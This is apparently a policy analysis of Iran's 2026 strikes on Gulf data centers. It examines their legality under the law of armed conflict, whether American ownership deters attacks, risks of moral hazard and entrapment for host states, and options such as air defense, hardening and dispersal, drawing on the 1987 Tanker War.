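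American rules make it less likely that the Pentagon was storing data in Amazon's Gulf data centers. Its cloud contractors must keep its data in the United States, unless the equipment is on Defense Department premises or an official approves an exception. Some providers also have cloud regions only for the Pentagon. Microsoft's are in Iowa and northern Virginia, and Oracle's are in Chicago, Phoenix and Virginia. Amazon has similar regions but does not publish their locations.

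Running AI models is a more plausible use. Data takes time to travel, so an army that needs fast answers has reason to use computers near the fighting. American forces reportedly used Anthropic's AI model Claude during the war, and Amazon is a major provider of Claude's computing. But the model could have run at an Amazon site in Indiana or a military data center rather than in the Gulf.

Besides the United States, the militaries of the UAE, Bahrain or another country fighting Iran could have used the sites. Iran's bombardment of the UAE and Bahrain began an armed conflict with both, so work for their armed forces could also count as a contribution to military action.

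The July strikes are harder to justify on the available facts, because Amazon's Bahrain region had been offline for about three months by then. An offline site contributes nothing to current operations, so Iran would have needed evidence of planned military use or of equipment still running outside the public service, and it has published none.

### The rule on doubt

An attacker that is unsure whether a building is a military objective must treat it as civilian. Under the Pentagon's law of war manual, commanders must presume that an object is protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu 2026) points out that attackers must also do everything feasible to check beforehand.

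This makes the Iranian broadcast in March significant. If Iran really attacked the data centers "to identify" their role, it struck without first learning what it needed to know about them. But that reading depends on the translation of one verb. The Intercept's account says Iran wanted to "highlight" the sites' role, which would mean Iran thought it already knew what that role was.

An attacker does not need to be completely certain that a target is military. According to Just Security, the acceptable level of doubt depends on the target's value, the attack's chance of success and the harm to civilians if the attacker is wrong. The strikes were unlawful if nobody was using the sites for military purposes or almost certain to do so. Otherwise, their lawfulness would also depend on what Iran knew at the time. Moffet and Travers wrote that the strikes were probably war crimes but acknowledged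 that they had little information.

Cloud computing makes the presumption hard to apply because providers move work between buildings according to demand, and outsiders cannot see what a given site is processing. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that even the providers may not always know. Buzatu argues that the law should not treat every data center with some military connection as military, since that would abandon the presumption in the cases where it is needed.

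Secrecy also creates a problem for the defenders. An attacker can claim to have secret intelligence about a site, and the owner can disprove the claim only by revealing what its customers do there, which Amazon and the Pentagon both have good reasons to keep secret.

### Sites with both civilian and military customers

If a data center serves both an army and the public, most lawyers treat the whole building as a military objective. An attack on it is still lawful only if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive compared with the expected military advantage (the rule of proportionality) and the attacker takes feasible precautions to limit that harm.

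There are two main views on how these rules apply to the civilian part of the building. Suppose 50 of a data center's 1,000 servers process military intelligence and the rest belong to banks and hospitals.

- The United States and Israel hold that a building that cannot be attacked in parts is military as a whole. The attacker need not count damage to the other 950 servers. It must still count injuries to staff and damage to nearby buildings.
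- The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the attacker must count the 950 servers as civilian damage. It must also consider narrower methods, such as a cyberattack on the 50 or a strike on only the part of the building that holds them.

The American view of the law gives American-owned data centers less protection. If Iran applied it to a site used partly for military work, the loss of every bank's servers in the building would not count against the attack's legality. The United States could object that no military work was taking place, but under its own view it could not easily object to the damage to civilian servers.

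Moffet and Travers go further than the ICRC, arguing that a missile or drone cannot hit only the military servers in a shared building, so attacking the building may be indiscriminate. They rely partly on a rule against cyberattacks on a mostly civilian data center when a more focused attack is possible. That rule is harder to apply to a drone strike when the attacker has no more precise option. The prevailing view is that military use makes the whole building a target, although civilian harm may still make the attack unlawful.

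The law also gives limited weight to much of the harm caused by the loss of a data center. An attacker must consider foreseeable physical harm, such as patients dying because a hospital lost its records, but not mere inconvenience. Just Security gives the example of people in Dubai who could not see their bank accounts, which would matter only if it led to something like severe hunger. Most of the known disruption in March was to payments, deliveries and business software. Lawyers also disagree about whether data is an "object", so it is unclear whether the customer data that Amazon permanently lost would count as civilian damage.

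States can reduce these risks by separating military computing from civilian computing, and the law requires them to take feasible steps to protect civilians from attack. Just Security describes three ways to do this:

- The armed forces can use their own data centers. South Korea has one for sensitive defense documents and operational plans.
- They can use commercial equipment in separate buildings. Amazon makes self-contained data centers that the Pentagon can install where it needs them.
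- If they must share a building, they can avoid ones that support hospitals, banks or other critical services.

Separating military computing from commercial data centers has drawbacks. Armies rent from commercial providers because those companies often have more capacity and better chips and software than governments can supply themselves. A separate military data center is also easier to identify as a target, though an attack on it would do less harm to everyone else.

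### How the legal position differs from the tankers'

In 1987 the reflagged tankers were neutral ships carrying no contraband, so Iran had no right to sink them. The American flag supported their claim to protection because the United States was not at war with Iran.

If the United States had joined the Iran–Iraq War, the US flag would have made the reflagged tankers enemy ships, liable to capture. On land, the nationality of a private building's owner does not determine whether an enemy may lawfully attack it. Amazon's ownership therefore neither gave its data centers legal protection nor made them lawful targets. The same rule would apply to a data center owned by an Emirati company.

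A promise of civilian use would be harder to verify for a data center than for a tanker. Inspectors can check a tanker's cargo at the port, and the cargo normally stays the same until the ship unloads. A data center can take on military work within minutes, with no visible change. A country at war also has no established procedure for searching servers, as it does for stopping and searching neutral ships. The United States could announce that it does no military computing at a particular site, and its rules on storing data at home would make this somewhat credible. But the host would need to make the same promise. The operators of Stargate UAE, for instance, may serve every Emirati government agency, and some of that work could be military.

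Hosting military computing can also draw a neutral country into a war. The Israeli military reportedly kept intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands until Microsoft cut off the responsible unit's access in 2025. UNIDIR warns that a country at war might feel compelled to strike such servers on neutral territory, which would widen the conflict. Kuwait was in a similar position in the 1980s, when it stayed out of the fighting but let arms for Iraq pass through its port.

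### What the strikes show about American ownership

Iran's statements suggest that Amazon's nationality helped make it a target. Most of the companies on Tasnim's list were American, and Iran justified the July strikes by citing Amazon's work for the American military. Andrew Reddie, a public policy professor at Berkeley, told CNN that to Iran an Amazon site "might as well have an American flag painted all over it".

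However, Iran also attacked refineries, oil exports and tourist attractions in the Gulf, so a data center there would have been in danger whoever owned it. The British company Pure DC suspended its investments in the region after one of its Emirati sites was damaged. Batelco, Bahrain's main telecommunications company, ran the site at Askar that housed Amazon's equipment. Having a Bahraini operator did not protect the site, though it is unclear whether Iran knew or cared who ran it.

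American ownership did not prevent the strikes, but this is weak evidence about whether it would deter an attack in peacetime, because the United States was already bombing Iran. A country under American attack has less reason to fear that hitting an American company will bring it into conflict with the United States. In 1987 Iran could still hope to avoid a war with the United States, which gave it a reason to be careful with American ships.

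The strikes also did not test an explicit promise to defend the data centers, since there is no public record of one. The tankers had such a promise and naval escorts, while Amazon's customers had only general American commitments to the host countries and air defenses that also had to protect many other places.

The record would also leave out attacks that Iran considered but decided against. By early August, CNN had counted at least five data centers hit by Iran or the United States, far fewer than the 29 targets on Tasnim's list. In April Iran threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, but news reports don't list it among the sites hit. Fear of American retaliation may have protected some of these places, but so may air defenses, a shortage of missiles or a decision to save missiles for later. The public evidence is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

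Rezaei's threat in November suggests another reason for Iran to leave some American-linked data centers standing. He said Iran would attack them if the United States resumed its strikes, using American investments within Iran's range to try to deter the United States. He claimed such attacks would bring down the American economy. TechSpot's *After Iran threatens to attack US data centers abroad* (2026) judged that they would not, though sustained attacks would probably hurt the Gulf's economy.

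## Whether an American link deters attack, and how it changes allies' behavior

Iran's threats against American data centers in the Gulf are meant to deter Washington. Its state broadcaster, PressTV, set them out in *Inside America’s $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026).

A patron that puts its people or property in an ally's country usually hopes the enemy will hold back for fear of drawing the patron in. Strategists call a small presence like this a tripwire. The evidence that tripwires work is mixed, and nearly all of it concerns soldiers. An American link may also lead an ally to take more risks because it feels safer.

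### Schelling's argument

The American economist Thomas Schelling gave the best-known account of tripwires in *Arms and Influence* (1966). During the Cold War, the United States and its allies kept about 12,000 troops in West Berlin, deep inside East Germany, though they could not have held it against a Soviet attack. *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea are a viable tripwire?* (Good Authority, 2018) quotes Schelling's explanation of what so few soldiers could do: "Bluntly, they can die."

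The argument has four steps:

1. The enemy cannot take the city without killing American soldiers.
2. Their deaths make it very hard for the president to stay out, because the public wants revenge or because backing down would damage the country's reputation.
3. The enemy foresees this and expects a much larger war.
4. It therefore leaves the city alone.

On this view, a treaty is a weaker deterrent because most treaties let each government decide how to respond. A president who wants to avoid a war can usually find a reason in the text, but would find it harder to justify staying out after American soldiers had been killed.

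James Fearon, another political scientist, later distinguished two ways to make a threat believable. A government can tie its hands, for instance with a public promise that would hurt it to break, or it can sink costs by spending money now that it would not spend on an ally it cared little about. A garrison can do both, but an American company's data center does neither very well, because the company spent the money and the government may have promised nothing.

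### Berlin, Korea and Belgium

West Berlin is weaker evidence for deterrence than it looks. Soviet and East German records released after Schelling wrote contain discussions of closing the border and restricting access to the city, but no plan to invade it, so there may have been no attack for the garrison to deter. A defender of Schelling could reply that nobody planned an invasion because the garrison had made the idea unthinkable, and the records cannot rule that out.

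Korea is a better test because the size of the American force changed. In March 1949 North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin asked how many American troops were there, and Kim said there might be 20,000, alongside a South Korean army of about 60,000. Stalin refused, and the American presence was one of his main reasons. By September North Korea estimated that 500 to 2,400 Americans remained. In April 1950 Stalin approved the invasion after Kim assured him that it would be over in days, before the United States could send reinforcements.

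This suggests that 20,000 troops deterred an attack because they could fight, whereas a few hundred were too weak to deter one. But other things had changed too. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb, and the Communists had won the civil war in China. In a January 1950 speech, the American secretary of state had also appeared to leave South Korea outside the area the United States would defend, though Soviet and Chinese officials privately dismissed the speech as a smokescreen. The United States entered the war within days of the invasion, so a small force can fail to deter an attack even when the country that sent it goes on to fight.

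Britain had no troops in Belgium before the First World War. Alfred von Schlieffen, who designed Germany's plan to reach Paris through Belgium, wrote in 1912 that the march was sure to succeed against the Belgian army alone but would be very difficult if the British were there too. A large British force might therefore have deterred Germany, but that is a guess, and we can't infer from it whether a small force would have.

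In 1914 and 1950 the attackers hoped to win before outside help could arrive. A missile strike on a data center leaves even less time for help because it is over in minutes, and reinforcements cannot undo it. Unless air defenses stop the missile, the patron can only punish the attacker afterward.

American deaths do not always lead to a wider war either. In October 1941 German submarines attacked two American destroyers and killed 126 sailors, but President Roosevelt did not retaliate. The United States eventually withdrew its forces after attacks killed Americans in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993. In the Tanker War, Washington accepted Iraq's apology for 37 deaths on the *Stark*, but it sank Iranian warships over the mining of the *Samuel B. Roberts*, which killed nobody. Washington's view of the attacker seems to have mattered more than the number of dead.

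### What Americans say they would support

Ward and Musgrave tested whether the presence of American troops makes the public more willing to defend a country. As they explained in Good Authority, they recruited 1,200 people online and showed each of them five pairs of scenarios in which one country attacked another. They randomly varied 15 features of the scenarios, which let them estimate each feature's effect separately.

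| Feature of the scenario | Compared with | Approximate change in support for intervention |
|---|---|---|
| A few thousand US troops in the victim country | No troops | +3 points |
| Tens of thousands of US troops there | No troops | +3 points |
| Alliance treaty with the victim | No treaty | +5 points |
| Even odds of success | Almost certain success | −6 points |
| Probable failure | Almost certain success | −15 points |
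| Several thousand US casualties expected | Several hundred | −8 points |
| More than 10,000 US casualties expected | Several hundred | −17 points |

The presence of troops mattered much less than the expected result and cost of the war. A small force had as much effect as a large one, which fits Schelling's view that the number of troops is not what matters, but neither had much effect.

Nobody had attacked the American troops in these scenarios, so the experiment did not test the effect of an attack. Musgrave and Ward tested that in two later experiments, reported in *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021). Hypothetical attacks on American troops abroad increased support for escalation only modestly. The pattern fit a desire for revenge better than concern for the country's reputation.

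This research does not establish that tripwires are misguided policy, although the Cato Institute, a think tank that favors a smaller American military role abroad, presents it that way. The experiments measured public opinion, and a president may retaliate without waiting for the public to demand it. An enemy may also expect more anger than Americans would feel, in which case the tripwire could still deter.

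Public promises appear to help build support for military action. Political scientist Michael Tomz found that Americans disapproved more of a president who made a threat and then backed down if 20 Americans had already died in the fighting. The University of Georgia's *Defense treaties affect support of military action* describes research that found more support for military action when the United States had a defense treaty with the country involved. People cited a moral obligation to keep promises, even if lives would be lost. This suggests that a formal commitment to a data center's host country would build more public support than the owner's nationality would.

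### Evidence that deployments can deter

*Being There* (Gartzke and Kagotani 2017) examines how often rivals started military disputes with 45 American allies between 1950 and 2001. It covers only years in which an ally had at least one established rival, which gives 1,130 observations. On average, 17 percent of an ally's rivals started a dispute in a given year, where a dispute could be anything from a threat to a war.

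They then compared disputes with American spending on troops:

- **Troops in the ally's own territory.** If spending on them grew 100 percentage points faster than the wider budget, the odds of a dispute fell by about 9 percent.
- **Troops elsewhere, with more weight on those close by.** A rise of 100 points in this measure roughly tripled the odds of a dispute. But the measure rarely moved so far. A more typical change of 17 points would raise the odds by about 21 percent.

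The benefit of having troops in the country is small and not very robust. A 9 percent reduction in the odds takes a 100-point difference, which means roughly doubling the spending in a single year. When Gartzke and Kagotani allowed for fixed differences between allies, such as geography, this benefit was no longer statistically significant, but the harmful effect of nearby troops was. They considered the adjustment unnecessary because few of the individual country differences were significant.

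One explanation is that troops in a country show how much Washington values that ally, because it could have spent the money elsewhere. Forces nearby are a less clear signal. The ally may count on them while its enemy doubts that they will come, and the enemy may test the commitment. If this is right, a Gulf state should not assume that American bases in a neighboring country will protect its data centers.

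*Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (Slack 2018) makes a stronger case for small forces. Slack argues that nationalism compels a patron to fight back once an enemy attacks the patron's soldiers, and that every government understands this. If the patron can also send larger forces after the war begins, the threat is credible, and the attacker does not invade because it expects to lose any territory it seizes.

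Slack adds that a determined attacker switches to methods, violent or not, that fall short of a conventional war. Iran responded to the tanker escorts in a similar way, laying mines in the convoys' path and avoiding open attacks on them. An enemy of a Gulf host could likewise sabotage a power line, launch a cyberattack or supply drones to an armed group. Even a tripwire that deterred every missile attack from Iranian territory might not stop any of these.

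### From soldiers to servers

These findings apply only partly to commercial data centers, and most of the differences make data centers a weaker deterrent than troops. An attack on troops modestly raises public support for escalation, apparently because people want revenge. A strike on a data center may kill nobody, because data centers have few staff for their size, and some or all of those staff may be local rather than American. The public seems unlikely to be angrier about destroyed servers than about soldiers' deaths.

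Amazon's spending in Bahrain also signals U.S. commitment less strongly than troops would, because the money is the company's. Gartzke and Kagotani attribute the effect of troops to government spending, which shows what the government values. Washington could send a clearer signal by paying for air defenses around the site, though much of the deterrence would then come from the defenses themselves.

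Slack's second condition is also hard to meet, because reinforcements that can retake lost territory cannot restore a burned-out building or the data inside it.

Even so, the tanker case shows that an attack on commercial property can trigger retaliation without any American deaths. Washington retaliated for the attack on the *Sea Isle City*, which flew the American flag, but not for the one on the *Sungari*, which was American-owned but flew a foreign flag. It had not promised to protect ships just because Americans owned them. A data center owned by an American company likewise has no promise of protection unless Washington makes one.

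The importance of the asset could partly make up for the small number of people. A president might ignore the loss of a tanker but not the loss of computing that American companies or armed forces rely on. But that importance also makes the site a more attractive target. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries seeking to hurt their rivals may increasingly target data centers. Data centers can be targets even without an American connection. Hall (2026), in *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets*, reported attacks in Russia and Ukraine as well as the Gulf.

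### A worked example

An American link can raise both the risk to an attacker and the reward it hopes for. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how these effects compare.

Suppose an attacker gains 10 from destroying a data center and would lose 40 if the United States punished the attack. The expected loss is 40 multiplied by the chance of punishment, so the strike is worthwhile to the attacker if that chance is below 25 percent.

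With no American link, the attacker estimates a 0.1 chance of punishment and an expected loss of 4, so it attacks. An American link acts as the tripwire Schelling described, raising the estimated chance to 0.4 and the expected loss to 16, which is enough to deter the attack.

If Washington can identify the attacker only half the time, and punishes no one otherwise, the attacker's expected loss falls to 8 and the strike becomes worthwhile again.

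The American link may also make the site a more valuable target, because hitting it hurts or embarrasses the United States. If this raises the gain from a strike from 10 to 18, the gain exceeds the expected loss even if Washington is certain to identify the attacker.

| Situation | Gain | Chance of identifying the attacker | Chance of punishment if identified | Expected cost | Attacker's net result |
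|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No American link | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 4 | +6 |
| Link raises the risk of punishment | 10 | 1 | 0.4 | 16 | −6 |
| Same, but half of attacks are deniable | 10 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 8 | +2 |
| Link also raises the gain | 18 | 1 | 0.4 | 16 | +2 |
| Link raises the gain and half of attacks are deniable | 18 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 8 | +10 |

In the fourth row, the link fails to deter the strike but still lowers the attacker's net result below the 6 it would get without a link. In the last row, the link makes the strike more attractive. Without it, an attacker with a 50 percent chance of being identified would face an expected loss of 2 and come out ahead by 8. With the link, it comes out ahead by 10. On these numbers, the link makes an attack less attractive only if Washington can identify the attacker more than two-thirds of the time.

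The true numbers are unknown, but Iran's list of mostly American targets and its officials' threats suggest that the American link adds to what Iran gains from an attack. Part of that gain does not depend on the owner's nationality. Frederic Schneider, a researcher at a Doha think tank, told Responsible Statecraft in *Iran has a powerful card up its sleeve for a new round of war* (2026) that the long-term harm to the Gulf would be to its reputation as a reliable hub. A strike on an Emirati company's data center would damage that reputation too.

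Deterrence depends on how much a strike adds to the attacker's risk of punishment. If the United States is already bombing the attacker, as in March 2026, an American link may increase what the attacker gains from a strike without adding much to the punishment it expects.

The example leaves out what happens to a potential attacker if it does not attack. A government that thinks it is losing a war, or soon will be, may attack even when the expected loss exceeds the expected gain. The example also assumes that the attacker judges the chance of punishment correctly. An attacker that wrongly puts that chance at 0.2 expects a loss of 8 and attacks, even though the true chance of 0.4 should have deterred it.

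### How protection can encourage risk

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear part of the loss. For example, a driver may take less care once insured. In an alliance, the protected state may pick quarrels it would otherwise avoid or spend less on its own defense.

People in countries that host American troops tend to give national defense a lower priority, according to War on the Rocks, an online magazine on security policy. This is true both of those who think the troops make them safer and of those who think the troops make them a target. The finding is about public attitudes, so it doesn't prove that governments spend less. But it suggests that a host could neglect its defenses even if its people consider the American presence dangerous.

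A host that expected American protection for its data centers might:

- build more of them within easy range of an enemy's missiles
- buy fewer air defenses
- let its armed forces use a site whose protection depends on its being civilian
- take a harder line in disputes with its neighbors

American companies face the same temptation. If Washington protects a company's site for free, the company has less reason to build somewhere safer or pay for spare capacity in another country.

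Kuwait's case shows how hard it is to tell whether protection has changed an ally's behavior. Kuwait supported Iraq both before and after the United States reflagged its tankers. Protection may have allowed it to continue a risky policy without making it adopt a new one.

Large data centers may also make a host government more cautious. A government with a $30 billion computing cluster within reach of Iranian missiles has a strong reason to avoid a war with Iran, and to urge Washington to avoid one. Iran threatens the sites to produce this effect. American investment in the Gulf could therefore restrain the host and the United States more than it restrains Iran.

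### Entrapment

A patron also risks being drawn into a war over its ally's interests. Onea (2024), in *How to entrap your protector*, uses the word entrapment for any process by which one ally leads another to fight over something it would otherwise not have fought over. Onea describes three forms:

- **Classic entrapment:** a weak state deliberately puts itself in danger of defeat and works on the patron's public opinion until the patron steps in.
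- **Emboldenment:** the weak state takes risks because it assumes the patron will rescue it, and the patron does so to preserve its credibility. This is moral hazard leading to war.
- **Reverse entrapment:** the patron draws the weaker state into the patron's own conflict.

Many scholars think the danger of an ally drawing its patron into a war is exaggerated. The political scientists Stephen Brooks, John Ikenberry and William Wohlforth wrote that it is almost impossible to find a clear case of this. Patrons know the risk and write treaties with escape clauses that limit when they must fight.

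Onea answers that these scholars looked for entrapment only in formal alliances. His example is the Crimean War. In 1853 Russia demanded what amounted to a protectorate over the Ottoman Empire. Britain had no treaty obligation to defend the Ottomans and did not want to fight, but the Ottomans refused the demand and drew Britain step by step into a war that killed some 750,000 people.

Drawing on a case from 1853, Onea argues that entrapment is more likely when the weaker state's loyalty gives the patron an advantage over a rival great power, and when the commitment is informal and has no clear limit. A single case cannot show how common entrapment is.

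The Gulf hosts meet both conditions. Washington wants them to build their AI industries with American rather than Chinese technology. Its commitments to them are mostly informal, and it has made no public promise to defend the UAE, which hosts the largest planned campus. Kuwait was in a similar position in 1987, and within a year the American promise to protect its tankers grew into an offer to help most neutral ships.

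Kuwait was probably not classic entrapment, however. Onea's test is whether the patron would have fought without the ally's efforts to bring it in. Washington had its own reasons to confront Iran, and Kuwait seems to have wanted protection for its trade, not an American war. It is also hard to imagine a Gulf government inviting defeat to bring in the United States over a data center. The more realistic danger is gradual commitment, in which Washington promises to protect one site, responds to an attack on it, and then finds that its reputation depends on protecting others.

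In 2026 the pressure ran mainly the other way, as the Gulf hosts came under fire in a war that the United States and Israel had begun. This resembles reverse entrapment, except that the hosts became targets whether or not they chose to fight. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026), an opinion article, blames Washington for making data center investment a "loyalty test" and then also using the sites for military work. There is no public evidence of military work at the Amazon sites that Iran struck. But a host could reasonably make the complaint about loyalty, because an American link exposes it to the consequences of American decisions.

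### Gulf hosts between American and Chinese suppliers

A small state can get better terms from a patron if it could turn to another one. Kuwait showed this in 1987, when Washington offered to protect all eleven tankers only after learning that Moscow might protect some of them. For a Gulf government that wants AI computing today, the alternative to the United States is China.

The hosts' bargaining power comes from what they can offer. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, from a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, reports that American technology companies are exploring moving some of their computing abroad and that Saudi Arabia and the UAE want to host it. Arab News' *The AI alliance rewriting Washington’s Gulf strategy* (2026) argued in July that the Gulf's importance to the United States no longer depends only on oil, shipping lanes and bases. Arab News is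 a Saudi newspaper with an interest in making that argument, but American companies' plans in the region support it.

Construction shifts bargaining power further toward the host. Before a campus is built, American companies can take their money to another country. Afterward, they have billions of dollars in buildings and equipment that they cannot easily move, and the host controls the land, power and permits. However, the host still depends on Washington for new chips.

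The Chinese option is less convenient for countries hosting AI compute than the Soviet one was for Kuwait. Kuwait chartered Soviet tankers and reflagged others with the United States, and neither arrangement interfered with the other. But a host that bought heavily from China could lose access to the American chips it wants more. The UAE has already agreed to reduce its AI ties with China as part of its bargain with Washington.

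A host's threat to switch to Chinese chips is credible only if Chinese companies can deliver enough chips of comparable quality and the host can adapt software written for Nvidia's products. If Washington doubts that the switch is practical, it can refuse the host's demands.

Iran nevertheless has a reason to leave Chinese-run sites alone, even if China never promises to defend them, because China is the main buyer of Iranian oil. The United States cannot offer a host this advantage. In the worked example, an American link adds to Iran's gain from a strike, whereas a Chinese link might reduce it. A host worried mainly about Iran could find a Chinese link attractive, though it would be of little use against an enemy that did not depend on China.

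The Gulf hosts' bargaining position changed during 2026 in ways that are hard to separate. Iran's attacks made the Gulf a riskier place to build, which weakened its governments' position with investors. But by August Washington had significantly relaxed its controls on chip exports to the UAE without clearly getting anything in return. It may have feared losing the UAE to China or wanted to help a partner that had suffered for hosting American forces. Either way, Washington gave up some of the leverage it could have used to set conditions on protection.

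### Conditions and deliberate ambiguity

A patron can reduce moral hazard and entrapment by attaching conditions to its promise. In the Tanker War, for example, the United States limited its protection to ships that carried no contraband. A promise to protect data centers could require the host to:

- keep military work off the protected site
- pay for a minimum level of air defense
- consult Washington before it joins a conflict or lets another country launch attacks from its territory
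- accept that the promise lapses if it attacks first

These conditions are hard to enforce, particularly the ban on military work, because such work is difficult to detect in a shared data center. An enemy could also claim that the host had broken the terms and that Washington's promise no longer applied. If Washington agreed, it would appear to have abandoned an ally under attack, so it might feel obliged to respond anyway. A host that expected this would not take the conditions very seriously.

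Conditions also bind only the state that accepts them. In 1987 Iraq was the most provocative actor, and no agreement between Washington and Kuwait could restrain it. An agreement with the UAE today would not restrain Israel or the United States.

The United States could also stay vague about whether and how it would respond to an attack. The hope is that both the enemy and the ally would behave cautiously, because the enemy could not rule out retaliation and the ally could not rely on it. Vagueness also lets the president match the response to the attack.

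The evidence is discouraging. Gartzke and Kagotani argue that flexibility weakens deterrence because the ally and its enemy can reach different conclusions about what the patron will do. In the worked example, the strike is no longer worthwhile once the chance of punishment reaches 0.25. If the host believes the chance is 0.4 and the enemy believes it is 0.2, both feel safe, so the host takes risks and the enemy attacks. Onea adds that vague commitments carry the greatest risk of entrapment because the patron has no clear point at which it can stop.

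A patron could name the sites or countries its promise covers and leave open how it would respond to an attack. Being vague about coverage invites attacks on targets that may fall outside the promise, as may have happened with the *Sea Isle City*, which was outside the escorts' protection when Iran hit it. Leaving the response open does less damage, provided the enemy is sure there will be one.

### Calls for a declared American policy

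Gekker, Steratore and colleagues propose something close to this in *AI Security Priorities* (2026). They asked experts from industry, government and civil society what would do most to secure AI systems. The fourteen participants in the workshop that scored the options rated a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI as the most important.

The proposal calls for a detailed, largely classified document to guide officials on how to respond to different kinds of attack, and a short public statement warning adversaries of consequences without saying exactly what they are. Gekker and colleagues argue that this is urgent because private companies own most advanced AI systems and the government has not said how it would respond to an attack on them, so an adversary could reasonably conclude that the risk is acceptable. No government office is currently responsible for producing such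 a policy, so they suggest that outside researchers begin by studying which responses would be proportionate, what existing law allows and how adversaries would interpret different statements.

The case for acting early is sound because if Washington says nothing and then retaliates, it escalates the conflict without having had the chance to prevent the attack. Richer made a similar criticism of American policy before the attack on the *Sea Isle City*.

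The proposal is better suited to spying and cyberattacks than to missiles. Its examples of responses are economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences, which would add little to the pressure on Iran because it is already under heavy American sanctions. If the attacker in the worked example lost 20 from punishment instead of 40, the probability of punishment would have to reach 0.5 before the strike stopped being worthwhile, even if the attacker were certain to be identified.

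Any declared policy faces the problem of identifying the attacker. Gekker and colleagues say that the government can usually work out who carried out a major cyberattack but has more trouble proving it in public. They want the strategy to settle in advance how Washington would act when the accused state denies responsibility. That could raise the chance of punishment for deniable attacks, where the worked example shows that an American link is most likely to backfire, but it would not satisfy a court that wanted the evidence.

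One objection is that a public list of protected assets could draw attention to their value and weakness. This objection is weaker in the Gulf, where Iranian media published their own list in March, than in countries where no adversary has yet singled out data centers.

Some attacks might be impossible to deter by threatening punishment. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a scenario in which governments fear that a rival's advanced AI would upset the balance of power, and slow that rival's progress through sabotage or the threat of it. The paper rates the risk of war in this scenario as high. A government that thought its survival was at stake might expect to gain more from a successful strike than it would lose from punishment, so even certain punishment would not stop it. This danger applies mainly to sites that train the most advanced models, and much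 less to those that run banking apps.

The proposal also covers American AI systems and infrastructure but does not specify which foreign sites count as American. Stargate UAE has an Emirati developer, American operators and American chips. If the policy went by who owned the building, Iran could destroy the whole cluster without hitting a protected site. If it covered any site with American chips, Washington would be making promises to every country that bought them. Washington could instead make the promise to selected host countries, as it did with Qatar, and avoid deciding which data centers count as American.

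## Defending and replacing a fixed site

In 1987 the United States backed its promise to protect the tankers by sending warships to escort them. A tanker needed an escort only during a voyage, and it could wait in port or change course if the route looked too dangerous. A data center cannot move, so it would need ground-based air defenses at all times. Guarding the building would not be enough, because a data center also depends on power, cooling and network links that may run far beyond its fence.

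Air defense and hardening protect the site itself, while dispersal and backup capacity limit the harm if an attack succeeds.

| Measure | What it contributes | Who would provide it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air defense | Stops weapons before they arrive | Host, with help from the patron | Interceptors run out, and other places need them |
| Hardening | Reduces the damage from a hit or near miss | Developer or operator | Hard to add to a finished building |
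| Dispersal | Puts less at risk in any one place | Host and companies | Leaves more sites to guard and connect |
| Backup capacity | Keeps services running after a site is lost | Operator or customer | Someone must pay for spare chips |

The UAE is considering several of these measures for its planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi. In the Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, sources said the redesign includes drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming equipment. Builders would probably also use blast-resistant concrete and add backup power and cooling. Reuters could not determine how much the changes would cost, how long they would delay construction or how close officials were to a final plan.

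### Air defense

Air defense crews use radar to find an incoming weapon, then shoot it down or jam the signals it uses to navigate. The host would normally do this, because it controls its own airspace and private companies don't operate missile batteries. A patron can sell the host interceptors, share warnings from its satellites and radars, or send its own batteries if the host agrees.

Air defense cannot guarantee safety. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target and the defenders fire two at every incoming weapon. Each weapon then has a 4 percent chance of getting through. If the attacker sends 20, the defenders have only about a 44 percent chance of stopping them all, and they use up 40 interceptors, with another 40 needed for a second attack of the same size.

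Interceptor missiles can cost many times as much as the drones they destroy, so defenders have good reason to use guns and jamming instead where they can. Supply may be a harder problem than price. Air bases, cities, airports and refineries all need the same interceptors, so a battery that protects a data center may leave one of them with less cover. The Navy faced a similar shortage of ships in 1987, but it could send an escort elsewhere once the convoy had arrived, whereas moving a battery away from a data center ends the protection it provides.

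Placing an air defense battery beside a data center also has a legal drawback. The battery is a lawful target in war even if the data center is civilian, and attacks on the battery could damage the data center. Defenders would do better to place the battery farther away if its weapons can still cover the site.

### Hardening and dispersal

Thick concrete is most useful against fragments and near misses. Building underground gives more protection, and companies in the United States, China and Europe have put data centers in old mines, bunkers and caves. But a buried data center still needs outside power and has to release its heat, so some of its equipment usually remains near the surface.

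The Straits Times reported that Emirati officials are considering mountain sites for the most sensitive data, including data the military uses. This would also keep military work out of buildings with civilian customers.

Hardening a building is much easier before construction. The UAE expects to proceed with the first phase of the campus, with some changes to protect it from air attack. Spreading out the later phases would replace the original plan for a single campus of about 10 square miles.

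Spreading compute across several sites means one successful strike destroys less, but the defenders have more places to cover. It makes sense if the attacker is short of missiles, though a single well-defended campus may be safer if the defenders are short of interceptors. Spreading sites within one small country still leaves all of them within range of the same enemy.

Companies can reduce that danger by using sites in other countries. In March, analysts cited in Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) expected businesses to store data in more locations and Europe to gain. They thought the UAE would stay active in AI but might have to look abroad for sites. A host country that pays for data centers elsewhere gets safer computing but loses some of the jobs, influence and bargaining power it wanted from having them at home.

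The Gulf may also find it harder to attract tenants. OpenAI had planned to take 20 percent of the Abu Dhabi campus but had not signed a lease by mid-September, according to the Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). The Journal reported that the deal appeared to have stalled but did not establish that the attacks were the reason.

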